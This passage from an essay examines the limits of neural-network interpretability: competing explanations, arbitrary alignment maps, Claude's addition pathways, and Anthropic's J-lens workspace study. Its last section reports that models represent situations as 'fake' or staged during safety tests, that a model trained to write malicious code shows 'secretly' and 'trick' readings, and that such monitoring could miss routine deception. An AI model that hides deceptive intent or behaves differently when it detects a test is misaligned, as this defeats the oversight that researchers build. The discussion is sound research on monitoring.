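*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that the two methods are the same at a more abstract level. One can identify a number from 0 to 11 by combining its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The networks do something similar but less exact. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responds to about every fourth number, and combining several groups with different spacings leaves a single answer. Clock networks show the same pattern. Marr's levels allow both descriptions, because two procedures can differ in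 their steps and still share a broader strategy. But anyone who says that a network uses "the same algorithm" as another network, or as a person, needs to say at what level of detail the two match.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

The XOR network also has two descriptions. In the logical description, the first unit detects that at least one input is 1, the second detects that both are, and the output indicates that at least one input is 1 but not both. In the arithmetical description, the first unit counts the ones, the second is the carry, and the output is the last digit of the inputs' binary sum.

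An *interchange intervention* tests such descriptions by copying an activation from one run into another. When both inputs are 1, the first unit's activation is 2. If researchers copy that activation into a run where both inputs are 0, the second unit stays at 0 and the output becomes 2. The arithmetical description predicts this output, while the logical one predicts 1. But if researchers only check whether the output is above one half, both descriptions predict "yes" here and agree on every other swap, so the interventions can't distinguish them.

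Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a slightly larger network on XOR, with two layers of three units between input and output. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them.

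Larger networks were more ambiguous, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two units to five. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues knew every weight, so they knew exactly what calculation the network performed. They couldn't tell which simplified account of it was right, whereas Moore's experimenter couldn't tell which machine was in the box. They also counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations placed the same algorithm in different units, and many of the circuits presumably overlap. The networks are tiny by modern standards, and the results don't show that a large language model would have as many explanations. But they do show that complete access and perfect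 test scores don't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

### An interpretation that does the network's work

The steps of an algorithm needn't correspond to single units, so researchers often use an *alignment map*, which translates the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to stand for a step in the algorithm. The researcher swaps those numbers between runs, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network implements the algorithm.

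Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between an algorithm and a network can be arbitrarily complicated, it can make any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

They then found such maps in practice. They used test sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two names is repeated, then gives the other. Given a complicated enough map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of the interchange tests, although they couldn't do the task at all.

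It is like claiming that a page of random digits is a bread recipe in code. A long enough codebook can turn any page of digits into that recipe, because the codebook itself contains the recipe. Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about probes, and the problem remains when researchers intervene on a network instead of only observing it.

One reply is to restrict the codebook to rotations of the activations, which leaves it much less room to do the computation itself. Under this restriction, the match in a model with 410 million parameters improved roughly in line with the model's ability at the task, as one would hope. But there is good evidence that networks store some things in forms that a rotation can't pick out. Sutter and colleagues felt that their results favoured the restricted codebook, but admitted that they couldn't justify this formally.

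Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that works. That is sensible, but two explanations can be equally simple, as the example of A and B shows. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should prefer one explanation to a completely different one just because it uses one fewer unit.

Testing on new inputs seems to me a more promising answer if the inputs are new in the right way.

The complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A real mechanism for tracking repeated names should also work for new names, whereas a codebook that covers only Juana and Kristi would not.

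Some researchers reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. That is fair if the aim is to stop a model from making a particular mistake, but it doesn't support the claim that the model follows one algorithm and not another.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability has had successes that Uttal might have wanted for brain imaging. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel pathways. One produces a rough estimate of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

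When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the calculation. The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several other studies in which models' written explanations didn't match what produced their answers.

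The account of the two pathways is explanatory in form because it gives the steps and predicts what should happen if someone alters one of them. For example, interfering with the last-digit pathway should produce answers that are wrong but about the right size. Part of the evidence comes from new inputs, since some of the same components were active when the model had to add numbers in quite different contexts, such as working out a journal's year from its volume number.

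It isn't a necessary theory, though. Lindsey and colleagues traced the pathways through a simplified substitute for the model, which reproduces its behaviour imperfectly. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied other language models and concluded that those models add by a version of the Clock. The two accounts may be compatible, because finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition on a ten-hour clock. But the evidence against the schoolbook method is much stronger than the evidence for any detailed alternative.

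### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a more ambitious claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with, and that these therefore play the role of broadcast information in global workspace theory.

They found these with a tool called the *J-lens*. For each token, it measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, at that point or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Researchers can then list the words that the activations at any moment most incline the model to use. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

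This finding is a correlation, so they intervened by replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new word 70% of the time in two of the models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

The most revealing experiment used passages that didn't mention the language they were written in. The researchers swapped the model's Spanish component for its French one and gave the model different tasks.

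| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings during all four tasks but affected only the first two. A researcher could not have learned this from the readings alone. This is a clear example of Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's point that researchers may be able to decode information that the system does not use.

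The size of a signal was also a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the activity that represents a concept into the part the lens captures and the rest. The captured part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

The finding that the lens predicts what the model reports is weaker than it looks, because the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output. The results on silent reasoning are more impressive, since the method did not guarantee them. The lens also avoids the most serious part of the codebook problem, because Gurnee and colleagues calculated it from the model's responses to ordinary text and did not train it to fit the workspace theory.

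However, the swaps often failed. In a test with sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps of countries worked most often and swaps of number words least often. The model may process small numbers outside the supposed workspace, or the lens may detect them poorly.

### What the likeness licenses

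Davida Teller would have asked what follows if this part of Claude "looks like" a workspace. The researchers separately tested several functions that the two share, which makes this a much better analogy than one based on two graphs with the same shape. The analogy also led to a new prediction, that suppressing these representations would harm complicated reasoning but leave fluent speech intact, and the experiments confirmed it.

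But the likeness is partial. The theory relies on signals that travel back and forth between brain regions, while signals within a single step of a language model only go forwards. Gurnee and colleagues also say it is unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to ignition in the brain. They don't claim that the model reproduces the full architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

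Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the work by comparing it with the part of brain activity that is "consciously accessible". Concluding from this that Claude is conscious would require the further premise that anything with these functions has experiences. The study provides no evidence for that premise, and global workspace theory is disputed even for people, partly because of the results of Ferrante and colleagues. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that repeats a small part of the work on an openly available model, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

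Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* that they exchanged views with Lindsey during the study, and that parts of it changed in response to their questions. They were well placed to notice where the model departs from their theory, but supporters of a rival theory might have asked for different tests.

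### Reading a model's intentions

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for hidden motives. The readings from a model trained to write malicious code included the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the readings included "fake" and "fictional", which may mean the model represented the situation as staged.

Concluding from the word "trick" that a model intends to deceive someone is a reverse inference, so Poldrack's calculation applies. Suppose the word appears in 80% of conversations in which a model is being deceptive and in 2% of the others, perhaps because someone has asked about card tricks or phishing emails. If one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, finding the word raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to only about 4%. That is enough to justify examining the conversation more closely, but not to conclude that the model is being deceptive.

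Interventions can strengthen the case. When the researchers suppressed the representations of "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes showed new harmful behaviour. This suggests that recognising a test had prevented that behaviour. However, as with silencing a brain region, suppressing one representation may disturb others, so it matters whether suppressing similarly strong representations of unrelated words has the same effect.

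Asking the model is not a reliable alternative, as its account of adding 36 and 59 shows. Some of its reports are accurate. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept such as "lightning" into its activations and asked what it had detected, it usually named the right one. But a model that can report one kind of internal state may still be wrong about another, so researchers have to check each kind separately.

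Showing that an intention is absent is even harder. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the components that represent numbers did not change where the lines ended. The numbers appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required them. If training had made some form of deception equally routine, the lens might not show it either.
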